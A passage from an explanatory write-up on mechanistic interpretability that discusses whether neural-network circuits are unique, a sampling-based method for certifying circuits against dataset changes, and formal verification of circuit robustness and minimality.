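Some of the 85 circuits may be the same mechanism and differ only in parts they don't need, because the only requirement was the right output. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also finds that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient, and that zero ablation and resampling give completely different results for the same neurons.

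GPT-2 small has milder versions of both problems. Name completion has both a 13-head and a 26-head circuit, and the S-inhibition signal could represent either a name's position or whether the name comes before "and". Testing sentences for which these two interpretations predict different results can rule one out. The XOR experiments couldn't do this because their network has only four possible inputs apart from noise.

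### Guarantees against changes in the examples

*Certified Circuits* addresses the variation between samples with a guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs an existing search on what is left, and repeats this many times. A component is certified as in the circuit if the searches include it at a rate above a threshold $\tau$, and as out if they exclude it at a rate above $\tau$. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves it out of the final circuit. The certificate covers up to

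$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example.

The formula works because a changed example can affect a search only if it survives the random deletion. The deletion removes all $r$ changed examples with probability $p^r$, so the inclusion rate can fall by at most $1-p^r$. The formula gives the largest $r$ for which a rate of $\tau$ can't fall below one half, so the component keeps a majority of the votes, though its rate may drop below $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.9$, the certificate covers up to four changed examples, but each search uses only about a tenth of the examples.

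The method works on full-sized models because it treats the search as a black box. The tests covered neurons in ViT-B and two convolutional networks, and EAP-IG edges in GPT-2 small on name completion and year comparison. On unusual images, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, they had up to 80% fewer edges with the same or better accuracy.

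The guarantee means that a result is stable, but the result can still be wrong. In one example, the method kept neurons for a crocodile's teeth and dropped one for a bird that appeared in only some of the photographs. If every photograph had shown water, the method could have certified a water neuron too. It would also certify any mistake that the search made on every sample.

### Guarantees over a range of inputs

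Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something about the circuit's behaviour instead. They join a copy of the circuit to the full model and use a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. They seek two guarantees:

- **Input robustness:** For every image within a small distance of the chosen ones, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the model's, with the rest of the network fixed at constant values.
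- **Patching robustness:** On the chosen images, the circuit stays within $\delta$ whatever values the other components take, as long as some input in a given region produces those values.

The second guarantee answers a common objection to ablation, that the result depends on the replacement value. The method was tested on standard image models from verification research. Circuits found by checking only sampled inputs could stop agreeing with the model after infinitesimal changes.

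Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". In their example, a model has six components that compute $x_2,\ x_1,\ x_1,\ x_1\oplus x_2,\ x_1\oplus x_2$ and $0$, where $\oplus$ is XOR. The model XORs all six outputs to get $x_2$.

| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | Components 1 to 5 |
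| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit is smaller | Component 1 |

The circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 looks minimal if we remove components one at a time, but we can remove 2 and 3 together because they cancel out. A single pass that deletes components one by one, as ACDC does with edges, therefore doesn't guarantee a small circuit. Repeating the pass until no single component can be deleted guarantees local minimality, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the model's size, and each check may need a proof that takes a lot of computation.

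The last two circuits in the table share no components, yet both compute $x_2$ for every input. Proving that a circuit always agrees with the model therefore doesn't prove that it is the only circuit that does.

These guarantees would also need adapting for GPT-2, because a small change to a token's vector usually doesn't correspond to any text, whereas a small change to an image gives another image. Patching robustness would be more useful for GPT-2, since it could cover every replacement value that a chosen set of prompts can produce.
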